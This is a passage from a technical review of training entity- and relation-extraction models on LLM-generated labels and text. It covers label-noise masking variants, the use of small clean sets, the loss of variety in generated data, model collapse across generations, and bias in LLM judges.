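|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
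| BC5CDR | 69.6 | 64.4 | **70.7** | 68.8 | 68.4 | 83.6 |
| NoiseBench | 73.7 | 73.6 | 73.5 | **75.7** | 74.7 | 89.9 |
| OntoNotes | 58.7 | 56.9 | **59.5** | 56.6 | 58.2 | 76.1 |
| Wikigold | 62.2 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 63.2 | **63.5** | 73.4 |

The best variant for each dataset raised F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points. The largest gain on a single set of labels was 4.6 points, on Wikigold labels with many false positives. With XLM-RoBERTa, a larger student, the gains per dataset were 1.2 to 1.6 points. Four existing noise-robust losses changed DistilBERT's averages by less than a point.

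These gains are small. Plain training on LLM labels scored 11 to 17 points lower than training on clean labels, and the best variant recovered 5% to 12% of that difference.

Masking all disagreements with a single threshold lowered DistilBERT's F1 by 1.7 points on average and XLM-RoBERTa's by 3.8. The team attributes this to the student's confidence being distributed differently on tokens labelled O and tokens labelled as entities. Since most tokens are O, a shared threshold masks many correct labels and keeps many wrong ones. With DistilBERT, giving each group its own threshold but masking both at once also did worse than plain training, probably because it removed too much of the training signal.

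The team also tested an oracle that uses the clean labels to mask every token with a wrong label. On NoiseBench, its scores were close to those from training on clean labels. Developers who could reliably find wrong labels could therefore leave them out instead of correcting them.

A second, more realistic oracle masks a wrongly labeled token only while the student disagrees with its label. It also helped a lot, but less than the first. The difference comes from errors the student has already learned to reproduce. The student agrees with the label on those tokens, so no method that looks for disagreements can find them. In NoiseBench, students learned real label errors from the start of training, which may be why practical masking achieves so little of the oracles' gain.

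Other methods find wrong labels by looking at how training examples relate to one another. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) treats a text as suspicious if its internal representation stays far from its assigned label during training or moves around a lot. The method gives each suspicious text one or more candidate labels from its nearest neighbours among the other texts, then trains another model on these candidates. Khan and Misri cite an average gain of about 7 points for a BERT classifier. The method needs an estimate of the error rate to decide how many texts to treat as suspicious. It also depends on correctly labelled neighbours, which a text lacks if its error is systematic.

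### Why choosing a variant needs clean labels

Developers can expect the gains of 0.8 to 2.0 points only if they know which variant will work best. In nine of the 12 sets of labels, the best variant targeted the most common kind of error. But developers can't know the mix of errors in their own generated labels without comparing some of them with clean ones.

A validation set with generated labels cannot replace one with correct labels, because it contains the same kinds of errors as the training set. A student model that reproduces those errors scores better on it than one that has learned to avoid them.

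Choosing the wrong variant can give worse results than plain training. With XLM-RoBERTa, the entity variant lowered F1 on Wikigold from 67.3 to 62.2. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the missing variant if no kind of error clearly dominates. Using it on all four datasets would have raised average F1 by 0.7 points with DistilBERT and 0.9 with XLM-RoBERTa, although F1 on NoiseBench would have fallen slightly with both models.

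A sample of 100 sentences may be enough to choose a variant. In NoiseBench, 100 sentences contain about 165 entities. At the error rate of gpt-oss with the basic prompt, a reviewer would find around 60 errors in them, including about 45 false positives and type errors and only ten missing mentions. This mix clearly favours the entity variant, which was the best one for these labels with DistilBERT. On a dataset with fewer errors or a more even mix, 100 sentences might not be enough.

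### What to do with a small clean set

Many older methods for noisy labels used clean examples only for validation, for instance to decide when to stop training. In 2023, Dawei Zhu and colleagues found that simply training on the clean examples removed most of the advantage of the more sophisticated methods, even with only five examples per class. On many benchmarks, training on just 50 clean labels matched or beat some methods that used a large noisy dataset.

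Their work mostly concerned labels from rules and knowledge bases, which are often worse than those from current language models. But it suggests a useful test for any filter or noise-robust loss, comparing it with simply adding the clean labels used to set it up to the student's training data. Merdjanovska and colleagues didn't make this comparison because they assumed no clean data was available, and they cite the study as a reason for that assumption.

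Clean examples can also improve the generator's labels. Zhang and colleagues put 100 human-labelled sentences into every prompt so that DeepSeek-V3 could learn the annotation conventions before labelling the other 2,000. A BERT student trained on these labels scored about 10 F1 points higher than earlier methods on the same five fields, though some of this lead probably comes from DeepSeek-V3 being a stronger generator. In separate tests on four other datasets, F1 rose with the number of examples. It levelled off at around 100 when the prompt contained the examples most similar to each sentence, but kept rising up to 500 when the examples were chosen at random.

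Filtering can't catch a systematic error, such as labelling "Japan" as a location in every football report, because repeated runs agree on it. A few clean examples in the prompt may be enough to correct it. No study has tested whether the same 100 clean sentences help more in the prompt or in the student's training set, but a project can use them in both.

A project can't use the labelled sentences in its prompt to estimate the remaining noise or test the student, because the generator has seen their labels and is likely to do better on them than on new text. With 200 labelled sentences, it could put 100 in the prompt and the training set, and keep the other 100 to measure the generator's errors and choose a loss. It would still need separate sentences for the final test, since a student will tend to look better on the examples that guided those choices.

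## Loss of variety in generated text and labels

A student model trained on generated data can perform poorly even when every label is correct, because the sentences are too alike. Models tend to repeat the same names and phrases, state each relation in the plainest way, and leave out sentences with nothing to extract. One round of generation is enough to cause this. Repeated rounds can narrow the data further, as *Learning to Generate and Extract* (2026) found for event arguments.

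### What narrow data looks like

The sentences in this table are invented. The left column imitates the output of a model asked for examples of the employer relation, and the right column imitates newspaper text.

| Model | Newspaper |
|---|---|
| Sarah Johnson works for Microsoft. | Maria Lopez joined Siemens in March. |
| John Smith works for Google. | Halden Bank's new chief economist, Ivo Brandt, expects a recession. |
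| Sarah Johnson works for Apple as an engineer. | After nine years at Norvik, Aino Salo is leaving. |
| Michael Chen works for Google in California. | "We were late," said Tom Reed of Aldra Foods. |
| John Smith joined Microsoft in 2019. | Priya Nair teaches chemistry at Leeds University. |
| Sarah Johnson joined Google as a designer. | More managers are leaving before they turn fifty. |

Every triple in the left column would be correct, but the model's six sentences contain only three people, three employers and two ways of expressing the relation ("works for" and "joined"). The newspaper's sentences contain five of each, and one sentence has no entity.

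A student trained on the left column could do well by looking for "works for" or "joined", and would then miss "said Tom Reed of Aldra Foods". It could also memorise the few names, which is why Kulkarni and Rajeev P took their names from a knowledge base. Since every training sentence contains a fact, the student never learns when to return nothing.

### Why models repeat themselves

A language model writes likely text, and it usually handles each request separately. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) attributes repetition to this lack of memory between batches. If a model names an employee Sarah Johnson 5% of the time, 1,000 separate requests will produce that name about 50 times. A higher temperature makes word choice more random but, according to the same paper, doesn't control which ideas the model expresses.

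Training a model to follow instructions also makes its output less varied, as *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) notes. *FAME* (2025), a dataset of fictional actors in five languages, gives the example of generated Italian characters, who are mostly called Maria or Giuseppe and come from Rome or Milan. *FAME* uses a software library to choose the names instead.

The bias towards explicit statements comes partly from the task, because a model asked for a sentence expressing a relation tends to state it directly. *Explicit vs. Implicit Biographies* (2025) adds that implied relations are hard to generate, because the model has to imitate the reasoning a reader would use to infer them.

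### Measuring variety

No single measure captures all of these losses.

| Measure | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | The share of word sequences of length n that are different | New names raise it even if the relation is always worded the same way |
| Embedding distance | The average distance between sentences that a model has turned into vectors | Whether sentences differ in topic or in how they express the relation |
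| Entity overlap | The share of names in one dataset that also occur in another | Everything about the sentences around the names |
| Label entropy | How evenly the examples are spread over the labels | Variety within each label |

In the invented sample, 24 of the model's 32 two-word sequences are distinct (75%), compared with all 43 of the newspaper's. The model's label entropy is 0 because every sentence has the same relation. The newspaper's is 0.45 because one of its sentences has no relation. The two columns have no entities in common, but entity overlap does not measure which column is more varied.

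Dataset size affects some of these measures. As a dataset grows, its vocabulary gets larger and its share of distinct n-grams falls, so comparisons need samples of equal size.

Han and colleagues measured the average similarity between sentences written for the same relation, where a lower score means more variety. Their four datasets cover chemicals and proteins (ChemProt), drug interactions (DDI), general web text (SemEval) and news (CoNLL04). They used Llama 3.1 70B to generate text.

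| Dataset | Plain prompt | Specified attributes | Combining two examples | Real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| DDI | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| SemEval | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| CoNLL04 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

Both improved prompts made sentences for the same relation less alike, though real text was more varied in every case. But on every dataset except DDI, specifying attributes raised the overall average similarity, because it made sentences for different relations more alike. Perhaps this was because the prompts used the same set of styles for every relation.

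Text generated by the method that combines two examples had a larger vocabulary than the real text on three datasets, but those generated sets were two to three times as large as the real ones. On SemEval, where the sizes were similar, the generated text had 9,425 different words and the real text had 19,268.

### When more examples stop helping

In *How to Unleash the Power of Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found an early sign that generated data has a limit. They gave a small RE model eight human-labelled examples per relation, then added increasing numbers of examples written by GPT-3.5. For comparison, they added the same numbers of human-labelled examples instead. The table gives micro-F1 on TACRED and on SciERC, a dataset of scientific text with seven relations.

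| Added per relation | TACRED, generated | TACRED, human | SciERC, generated | SciERC, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| 8 | 31.6 | 30.7 | 48.3 | 57.1 |
| 16 | 34.8 | 31.9 | 58.6 | 65.2 |
| 32 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 57.7 | 72.1 |
| 48 | 37.9 | 34.0 | 51.6 | 74.3 |
| 64 | 36.7 | 34.4 | 54.5 | 75.4 |
| 72 | 35.7 | 34.6 | 49.6 | 75.9 |

Scores kept rising with more human examples, but with generated examples they peaked at 48 examples per relation on TACRED and 16 on SciERC, then fell.

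Xu and colleagues blame label noise. They checked 100 generated examples per dataset by hand and found about 78% to be correct and of good quality. But there is no obvious reason for the share of errors to grow as examples are added, whereas the proportion of generated text in the training set rises from half with eight added examples to 90% with 72. Wrong labels, repetitive sentences and other differences from real text could all do more harm as that proportion rises, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

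With a newer generator, scores fell in a similar way on only one of four datasets. When Han and colleagues used the plain prompt for ChemProt, the student's micro-F1 fell from 61.4 with 1,000 generated sentences to 53.5 with 3,000. On the other three datasets, it rose with each increase in size. With the method that combines examples, scores were highest at the largest size on all four datasets. This fits the idea that varied data keeps helping as more is generated, but the ChemProt result is noisy, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points over three runs.

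### Asking for different examples

Li, Dai and Li (2025), in *Generating Diverse Training Samples for Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, tried to increase variety without losing correctness. Their generator was a small, older model, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2. Each prompt explained one relation and gave a human-labelled example of it. They compared two ways of generating:

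- All at once, the model writes 32 examples in a single reply.
- One at a time, each new example goes back into the prompt, so that the model can see what it has already written.

In most versions, the prompt also asked for examples as different as possible from those shown.

They then fine-tuned the generator with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The preferred answer was another real example of the relation. The rejected answer was one of three kinds:

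1. A real example of a different relation, with its label changed to the requested one.
2. An example from the prompt with new entities and a few changed words.
3. An exact copy of an example from the prompt.

The first kind discourages wrong labels, and the other two discourage repetition. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on half of a dataset's relations and generated examples for the other half, then swapped the halves, so that the generator was never fine-tuned on the relations it wrote about.

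The table gives the micro-F1 of a student trained on 16 examples per relation. TACRED-Revisit and Re-TACRED are corrected versions of TACRED.

| Training examples | TACRED | TACRED-Revisit | Re-TACRED | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, no request for variety | 21.8 | 24.1 | 33.6 | 27.0 |
| One at a time | 21.5 | 24.2 | 41.5 | 28.4 |
| One at a time, with DPO | 28.0 | 29.3 | 40.3 | 45.1 |
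| All at once | 27.7 | 31.1 | 36.7 | 47.5 |
| All at once, with DPO | 26.9 | 28.0 | 45.7 | 54.5 |
| Human-labelled | 30.0 | 30.8 | 56.5 | 74.1 |

Asking for variety made a clear difference only on Re-TACRED, where it lowered the average cosine similarity between examples by 0.051. DPO raised F1 in five of eight comparisons, by up to 17 points. But with 32 examples per relation on TACRED, it lowered F1 from 36.0 to 26.4 when examples were generated all at once.

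Showing the model its earlier output can make the results worse. Without DPO, generating examples one at a time was worse than generating them all at once on three of the four datasets. Li and colleagues suggest that the model imitates the growing list of examples and follows the request for variety less closely. With the list limited to four examples, the model often repeated ones that had dropped out of the prompt, and F1 on SemEval fell from 45.1 to 30.5.

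In the published examples for a person's country of death, the model without DPO or the request for variety wrote fragments such as "Wang Zhiyuan computer scientist died Beijing age 62", and later repeated that one exactly. With both, it varied the verb, using "died", "passed away", "expired" and "ended his life", but all six sentences still name the person first, then the death, then "in" and the country.

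The gains levelled off at about 32 generated examples per relation and shrank as more human labels became available. Adding examples generated one at a time raised F1 on TACRED from 22.1 to 33.5 with eight human examples per relation, but made no difference with 32 human examples. These figures are slightly biased in the method's favour because the team reported whichever number of generated examples worked best.

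### Choosing varied facts

A project can also make the facts more varied before generating any text. *Relation Extraction in Underexplored Biomedical Domains* (Delmas, Wysocka and Freitas, 2023) did this for relations between organisms and the chemicals they produce, using the LOTUS database. LOTUS has over 533,000 such relations from more than 88,000 articles, but 20% of the organisms account for over 72% of the relations.

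Their sampler adds one article at a time. It computes the entropy of the organisms in the articles chosen so far, using the share of relations that involve each organism, and does the same for chemicals. It then picks the article that brings both entropies closest to their maximum. Suppose the sample has three relations, all about thale cress, a heavily studied plant. A fourth relation about thale cress would leave the organism entropy at 0, while one about a fungus would raise it to 0.56.

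The team selected 500 articles from each of four broad groups of organisms. For each article, Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, generated new abstracts from the title, some keywords and the known relations. The table compares student models trained on these abstracts with student models trained on abstracts generated from randomly chosen articles.

| Student | Articles | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
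| Seq2rel | Random | 62.4 | 26.8 | 37.5 |
| Seq2rel | Varied | 61.5 | 30.7 | 40.1 |
| GPT-2 | Random | 42.6 | 32.7 | 37.2 |
| GPT-2 | Varied | 28.5 | 39.4 | 33.0 |
| BioGPT | Random | 56.4 | 38.8 | 46.0 |
| BioGPT | Varied | 52.5 | 41.2 | 46.2 |

Training on varied articles raised recall and lowered precision for all three student models, so F1 improved clearly only for Seq2rel. The test set may also favour the varied sample, because the team used the same sampler to choose the 200 test abstracts.

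Generating the text mattered far more than choosing the articles. BioGPT trained on the original abstracts of randomly chosen articles had an F1 of only 27.6, because many of those abstracts don't mention the organisms and chemicals in their labels.

The sampler varies the facts but not how the model expresses them. Delmas and colleagues say the generated abstracts use a narrower range of styles than human-written ones. They also note that every generated abstract contains at least one relation, and that their filter checks only whether the names are present, not whether the text states the relation.

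### Examples that are too easy

Another way to examine a dataset is to watch a student learn it. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, recorded three quantities for each training example:

- Confidence is the average probability that the student gives the correct label during training.
- Variability is the standard deviation of that probability.
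- Correctness is the share of checks at which the student's prediction is right.

Suppose there are two possible labels and four checks. If the probabilities of the correct label are 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.96, confidence is 0.94, variability is 0.02 and correctness is 1. This example is easy, and the student has little left to learn from it. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, confidence is 0.55, variability is 0.27 and correctness is 0.5. This example is ambiguous. Ambiguous examples are often close to the boundary between two labels, which makes them more informative.

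Lago and colleagues tested sentiment and emotion classification, part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing (finding the grammatical links between words), but not NER or RE. They generated the data with open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. In the two classification tasks, most of the generated datasets were easier to learn than the human one. Gemma 27B produced almost no hard examples for emotions, but its part-of-speech data resembled the human data. For parsing, the generated data lacked easy examples, probably because the models made too many errors.

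The generated training data was easy, but student models trained on it were less accurate on sentiment (38% to 43%) than those trained on human data (58%). Changing the prompt, even to request ambiguous examples, had no consistent effect on the difficulty of the generated data.

The team also removed near-duplicates, and often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much text as the human data contained to end up with the same amount. Part-of-speech tagging, like NER, labels every word, but the results may not carry over to extraction, where most words are labelled O.

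### Variety can cost accuracy

Pushing a model away from its most likely output can also produce more wrong labels. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) makes this point about raising the temperature. A model asked for an unusual example of the employer relation might write "Tom Reed advises Aldra Foods" or "Aldra Foods has sued its former finance chief, Tom Reed". Neither sentence clearly states that Reed works for Aldra Foods now. In ProgGen, labels were also wrong more often when the prompts varied topic and style.

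Li and colleagues didn't check the labels of their generated examples directly, so it's unclear whether label errors explain why DPO lowered F1 in some cases. Some of the variety may also be of little use. For example, "Bob Smith expired in China" has a correct label, but few people would write it.

Filtering for correctness can reduce variety. Suppose a dataset has 900 plain sentences and 100 unusual ones, all correct. If a filter keeps 95% of the plain sentences but only 60% of the unusual ones, the share of unusual sentences falls from 10% to 6.6%. Filters based on agreement between runs are likely to do this, because models answer less consistently on difficult text.

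It's safer to get variety from a source outside the model, such as a program that supplies names or document types. *Privasis* (2026), which built a large set of invented private records, found that variety of meaning dropped sharply when the type and format of each record were no longer specified. Rewriting real text also works. *Generative Data Refinement* used a model to remove toxic language from real online posts, and the result was slightly more varied than the originals and much more varied than conversations the model had invented. For extraction, a project would have to check that each rewritten text still matched its labels.

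### Balanced labels and real frequencies

Generated datasets often contain the same number of examples for every relation, and SynthIE deliberately made rare relations more common. This helps student models learn rare relations. When Han and colleagues added an equal amount of balanced generated data to the real training data, macro-F1, which gives rare relations as much weight as common ones, rose more than micro-F1 on the two most uneven datasets (3.2 versus 2.3 points on ChemProt, and 3.1 versus 1.0 on DDI). Balance alone wasn't enough, since data from the plain prompt lowered both scores on DDI.

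But balanced data also gives the student a false idea of how often each relation occurs. Suppose half of the training examples express the employer relation and half express no relation, while in real text the shares are 10% and 90%. If the student gives a real sentence a 70% probability of "employer", correcting for the real shares lowers it to

(0.7 × 0.1/0.5) / (0.7 × 0.1/0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9/0.5) = 0.21

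The right answer is therefore "no relation", although the student would have chosen "employer".

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Looking Beyond Label Noise*, showed that training on the wrong relation frequencies harms model performance even when humans assigned every label. They drew five training sets of about 10,000 examples from TACRED, each with relation frequencies further from the original than the last. The F1 of all three models they tested fell steadily from the first set to the fifth.

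They also proposed a correction that can be applied after training. It adjusts the bias b, the constant in the student's score for each relation r:

b′(r) = b(r) + ln P_real(r) − ln P_train(r)

In the example above, this lowers the score for "employer" by 1.61 and raises the score for "no relation" by 0.59, which again gives a probability of 0.21. On two distantly supervised datasets, versions of this correction raised the F1 of neural models by an average of 3.7 and 2.1 points. It didn't help consistently on the original TACRED, where the training and test frequencies already match.

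The correction needs an estimate of how often each relation really occurs, which Ye and colleagues took from a fifth of the test set, only about 58 sentences on the smaller dataset. It also assumes that the sentences for each relation look the same in training and in real use. Generated data often breaks this assumption, and the correction can fix the frequencies but can't add wordings that are missing from the student's training data. It also can't help if the training data has no examples of "no relation", because P_train is then zero and its logarithm is undefined. A project has to add such sentences before training, and ordinary unlabelled text is a good source of them.

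## Circularity when one model generates, checks and tests the data

Errors in generated data are easiest to find when something other than the generator checks the data. If a model labels "Japan" as a location in every football report, and the same model also learns from those reports, reviews their labels or generates the test data, nothing in the process reveals the error.

Using one model to generate, check and test the data can create three kinds of circularity, each of which causes a different problem. A model that learns from its own examples can lose rare cases. A model that judges generated labels can approve errors it would have made itself. A test set written by the generator measures how well the student imitates the generator, which may be a poor predictor of the student's performance on real text.

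### Learning from its own examples

In self-prompting, a model writes examples and later reads them in its own prompt, so its weights never change. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models in Zero-shot Relation Extraction*, used this method with GPT-3.5:

1. The model receives a relation's name and a short description, and proposes ten synonyms for it.
2. It writes sentences with triples for the relation and its synonyms. A program discards sentences whose entities have already appeared too often.
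3. It rephrases each remaining sentence in three ways.
4. For each test sentence, an embedding model finds the ten most similar examples and adds them to the prompt.

The table gives the F1 when the model had to choose between ten relations. Unlike FewRel, Wiki-ZSL has distantly supervised labels.

| Prompt | Wiki-ZSL | FewRel |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 71.2 | 80.1 |
| Own examples, without synonyms, entity limit or rephrasing | 66.8 | 80.0 |
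| Own examples, full method | 80.0 | 84.3 |

Without the steps that add variety, the model's own examples lowered F1 on one dataset and made no difference on the other. The full method helped most when there were many relations. Averaged over several sets of relations from FewRel, it made almost no difference with five relations (90.3 without examples, 90.2 with them) but added 11 points with 15.

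The model also had outside help from descriptions of what each relation means, but its output didn't always match them. The description defines "location" as one thing being within another, yet GPT-3.5 generated "located near" as a synonym. A sentence written for that synonym would be an example of the wrong relation.

*DocIE@XLLM25* used one 32-billion-parameter model, a version of Qwen2.5 trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, for every step. The model labelled the openings of about 5,000 Wikipedia articles, checked its own triples, and then extracted entities and relations from new documents with the most similar labelled article in its prompt. The information from outside the model was the Wikipedia text, a set of hand-written rules, and a prompt designed by people who had seen the task's training data.

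The relation F1 on the test set was only 3.3, which still placed fourth in the competition. The score was low partly because over a third of the model's outputs were unreadable. On Re-DocRED, the relation F1 was 3.0 over all documents and 6.9 over those with readable output. The researchers didn't run the model without the example article, so the results don't show whether the model's own labels helped.

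Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *S2ynRE*, obtained much larger gains from self-training, in which a model learns from labels that an earlier version of itself produced. GPT-2 first learned from a few human-labelled sentences and wrote thousands of new ones, with two entities marked but no relation given. The rest of the method works in rounds:

1. A BERT model trained on the human labels predicts the relation in each generated sentence.
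2. A fresh BERT model trains on these predictions, and then on the human-labelled sentences.
3. This new model relabels the generated sentences for the next round.

| Human-labelled SemEval sentences | BERT on human labels only | With self-training |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | 40.8 | 58.0 |
| About 650 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| 6,507 | 88.9 | 89.2 |

Across six datasets, the average gain was 11 points when only 1% of the human training labels were available and close to zero when all of them were.

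Every round uses the human labels last, so they can correct some of what the model learned from its own predictions. In a comparison on SemEval, mixing the human and generated sentences made the scores level off sooner. The method also used more human labels than the 73 listed in the table. To choose the best model in each round, the researchers used SemEval's development set of 1,493 labelled sentences, which a project with only 73 labels wouldn't have.

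*Class-Adaptive Self-Training for Relation Extraction with Incompletely Annotated Training Data* (2023) notes that self-training performs poorly on rare relations, and attributes its errors to confirmation bias, meaning that the model keeps learning from its own mistakes. A model that seldom predicts a relation produces few examples of it for training the next model. To counter this, the paper's method keeps more of the predicted labels for relations on which the model has high precision but low recall.

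### How a rare class disappears

The same weakness can lead to model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as a decline in performance as successive generative models train on more and more generated data. That paper applies the idea to repeated fine-tuning as well as to training from scratch. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) explains the decline as a gradual loss of information about the real data.

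A small example shows how this happens even if the model makes no mistakes. Suppose a real dataset has 200 sentences, and two of them express a rare relation. A model learns this 1% share exactly and writes 200 new sentences, which replace the real ones as the training set for the next model. On average, two of the new sentences will express the relation, but the chance that none does is

0.99^200 = 13%

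In that case the next model has no examples of the relation in its training data and can't generate any, so the relation is permanently lost. If one sentence remains, the next model learns a share of 0.5% and is more likely to lose the relation. The chance of losing it rises with every generation.

| Generations of replacement | Approximate chance that the relation has vanished |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
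| 2 | 28% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 71% |

A generator that prefers common relations would lose the rare one sooner. But if the 200 real sentences stay in the training set, the rare relation's two examples stay too, so it can't disappear completely.

In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) ran such a loop for 50 generations. They used logical expressions, such as "not (True and False)", because a program can check whether an expression is valid and true. They trained a GPT-style model with about 10 million parameters on 10,000 true expressions and used it to generate 10,000 new ones. They then trained a new model from scratch on the next dataset. To measure variety, they calculated how much of one expression would have to change, on average, to turn it into another.

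| Training set for each new model | Loss of variety |
|---|---|
| Only the latest output | 100%, by generation 39 |
| 90% of the previous training set, 10% new output | 68% after 50 generations |
| Equal shares of the original data and each generation's output | 30% after 50 generations |
| All earlier data plus an addition that is 90% new output and 10% fresh real data | 22% after 50 generations |

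Fresh data slowed the loss of variety but didn't stop it. For the growing dataset in the last row, variety fell by about 36% when the additions contained 0% or 1% fresh data, and by about 11% when they contained 25%.

Correctness, by contrast, improved. About 20% of the first model's expressions were false or invalid, although it had trained only on true ones. When each model trained only on the latest output, all the expressions were true by generation 6, but variety was already falling steeply. Anyone who checked only correctness would have thought the data was improving. Counting distinct expressions wouldn't have given an early warning either, because their number held steady until about generation 10.

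The main results come from one run per setting, although the collapse under full replacement began in the same way in repeated shorter runs. Natural language is also far more complex than these expressions.

### Whether keeping real data prevents collapse

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared adding generated data to the old data with replacing the old data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of children's stories, and each model wrote a new collection of the same size. The error on held-out stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when they were added. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tests whether keeping the original data helps, not whether humans must have written it.

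The team also proved a version of this result for linear models, where each generation adds some error to that of the previous one. The table shows how the errors add up, with the error of the first model, which trains on real data, set to 1.

| Training data | Generation 2 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, same amount each time | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Latest output only, in growing amounts | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
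| Real data and all output so far | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

In the last row, generation i adds an error of 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. In the middle row, generation i adds 1/i, and the sum grows slowly but without limit. So generating more data isn't enough by itself to prevent collapse in this model.

Keeping the original data worked less well for images of faces. The error still rose, though much more slowly than when generated data replaced the original, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

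Other results are less encouraging. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing that enough human data can prevent collapse but a small, fixed share can't. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% of generated data can stop a model from improving further. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites the same line of work and suggests that each round may need fresh real data.

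Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays below some limit, however many generations follow. A model can meet that condition and still stop improving as its dataset grows, which is called strong model collapse. Variety can also shrink while the average error hardly changes, because rare cases contribute little to an average.

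### What applies to a single round

Most information extraction projects go through only one round of generation and training. A generator produces the data, a student learns from it, and the student then labels real text instead of writing the next training set. Results about generation 10 or 39 don't apply to these projects, and there is no reason to expect a student to collapse just because its training data was generated.

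The losses of the first generation do apply. After one round, a dataset of 200 sentences in the example above has a 13% chance of missing a relation with a 1% share. With 2,000 sentences, the chance is practically zero, so a larger dataset solves this problem if the generator produces relations at the right frequencies. It doesn't help if the generator avoids the relation, and it doesn't lower the error floor set by the generator's labels.

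Some narrowing is visible after one round. Xu and colleagues measured the share of distinct three-word sequences in human and generated SemEval sentences.

| Sentences | Human | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| 1,000 | 96.8% | 88.8% |
| 10,000 | 88.6% | 74.3% |

A sample of 100 sentences would have hidden nearly all of the difference. Gains from self-training also levelled off after about 10,000 generated sentences, and the researchers suspect falling variety was the cause.

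Repeated training becomes a concern when a project fine-tunes its generator on generated examples or uses one student model to label data for the next. The project should then keep the original human data in every training set and count the examples of each rare relation after every round.

### Judging generated labels

A language model can review thousands of labels cheaply, so researchers increasingly use one as a judge. Golde and colleagues used Qwen3-235B in the FiNERweb check described earlier. It marked 6.0% of 66,329 annotations as wrong and found missing entities equal to another 6.1%.

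These figures imply a noise share of 6% to 9%. The exact share depends on how many of the wrong annotations marked real entities with the wrong type or span, because strict F1 counts those errors twice. Studies that check against human labels find far more noise. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared Qwen3-235B's labels with human ones and found a noise share of 27% to 39%.

The gap doesn't prove that the judge missed most of the errors, because the two kinds of figure measure different things:

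- FiNERweb has no fixed schema, so the judge could accept any plausible type.
- The judge saw the existing labels and looked for faults in them. A comparison with human labels starts from two independent readings of the text, which usually produces more differences.
- An entity that both the annotating models and the judge overlook doesn't count as missing.
- FiNERweb's passages had passed a filter for clean text with clear entities, and benchmark text hasn't.

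The two annotating models agreed exactly only 31.5% of the time, which shows that a judge could often accept one of several reasonable answers.

FiNERweb's judge model at least came from a different developer than the two models that labelled the data. In *DocIE@XLLM25*, the same model wrote and checked the triples, and the check reduced them from about 42,000 to 30,000. The check compared each triple only with the model's own description, so it could catch a swapped subject and object but not a misreading of the article, which would appear in both the description and the triple.

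A judge's count can be corrected if its own error rates are known. Suppose it flags a share s of the wrong labels and a share f of the correct ones. The true error rate e is then

e = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

When a judge flags 6% of all labels, the true error rate depends on the judge's own mistakes. If it catches every wrong label and never flags a correct one, the rate is 6%. If it never flags a correct label but catches only one wrong label in five, the rate is 30%. If it catches half of the wrong labels and flags 2% of the correct ones, the rate is (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02), or 8.3%. Only human labels can show which rate is right.

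### Whether judges favour their own outputs

A judge may also prefer answers that resemble its training data. *LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two models, LLaMA 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. The researchers trained each model on either its own or the other model's answers to 52,000 general instructions. They then had it choose the better of two answers and compared its choices with people's.

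| Judge | Trained on answers from | Agreement with people | Chose LLaMA 2-based answers | Chose Mixtral-based answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | No extra training | 67.3% | 39.4% | 58.9% |
| Mixtral | LLaMA 2 | 57.4% | 43.8% | 55.4% |
| LLaMA 2 | No extra training | 51.9% | 47.0% | 52.6% |
| LLaMA 2 | Mixtral | 56.5% | 43.7% | 54.9% |

After training on LLaMA 2's answers, Mixtral chose answers from LLaMA 2-based models 4.4 points more often and agreed with people 9.9 points less often. After training on Mixtral's answers, LLaMA 2 also chose answers from Mixtral-based models more often, but its agreement with people rose. Training a model on its own answers raised how often it chose answers from its own family by less than one point.

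The researchers conclude that a judge inherits preferences from the model that wrote its training data, but changes in how well the judges recognise quality could explain part of the result. Mixtral's answers were generally better, so a judge that gets worse at recognising quality will choose LLaMA 2's more often. After its extra training, Mixtral's choices were closer to chance on every measure in the table. LLaMA 2, which had been choosing almost at random, may have become a better judge.

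The study also used free-form answers, where length and style affect the choice. Entity labels have no style, so this kind of favouritism may matter less in extraction. Labelling conventions shared by the generator and the judge probably matter more. A judge that learned from a generator's labels is likely to agree that "Japan" is a location, and its approval then adds no evidence that the label is right.

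### Testing on generated text

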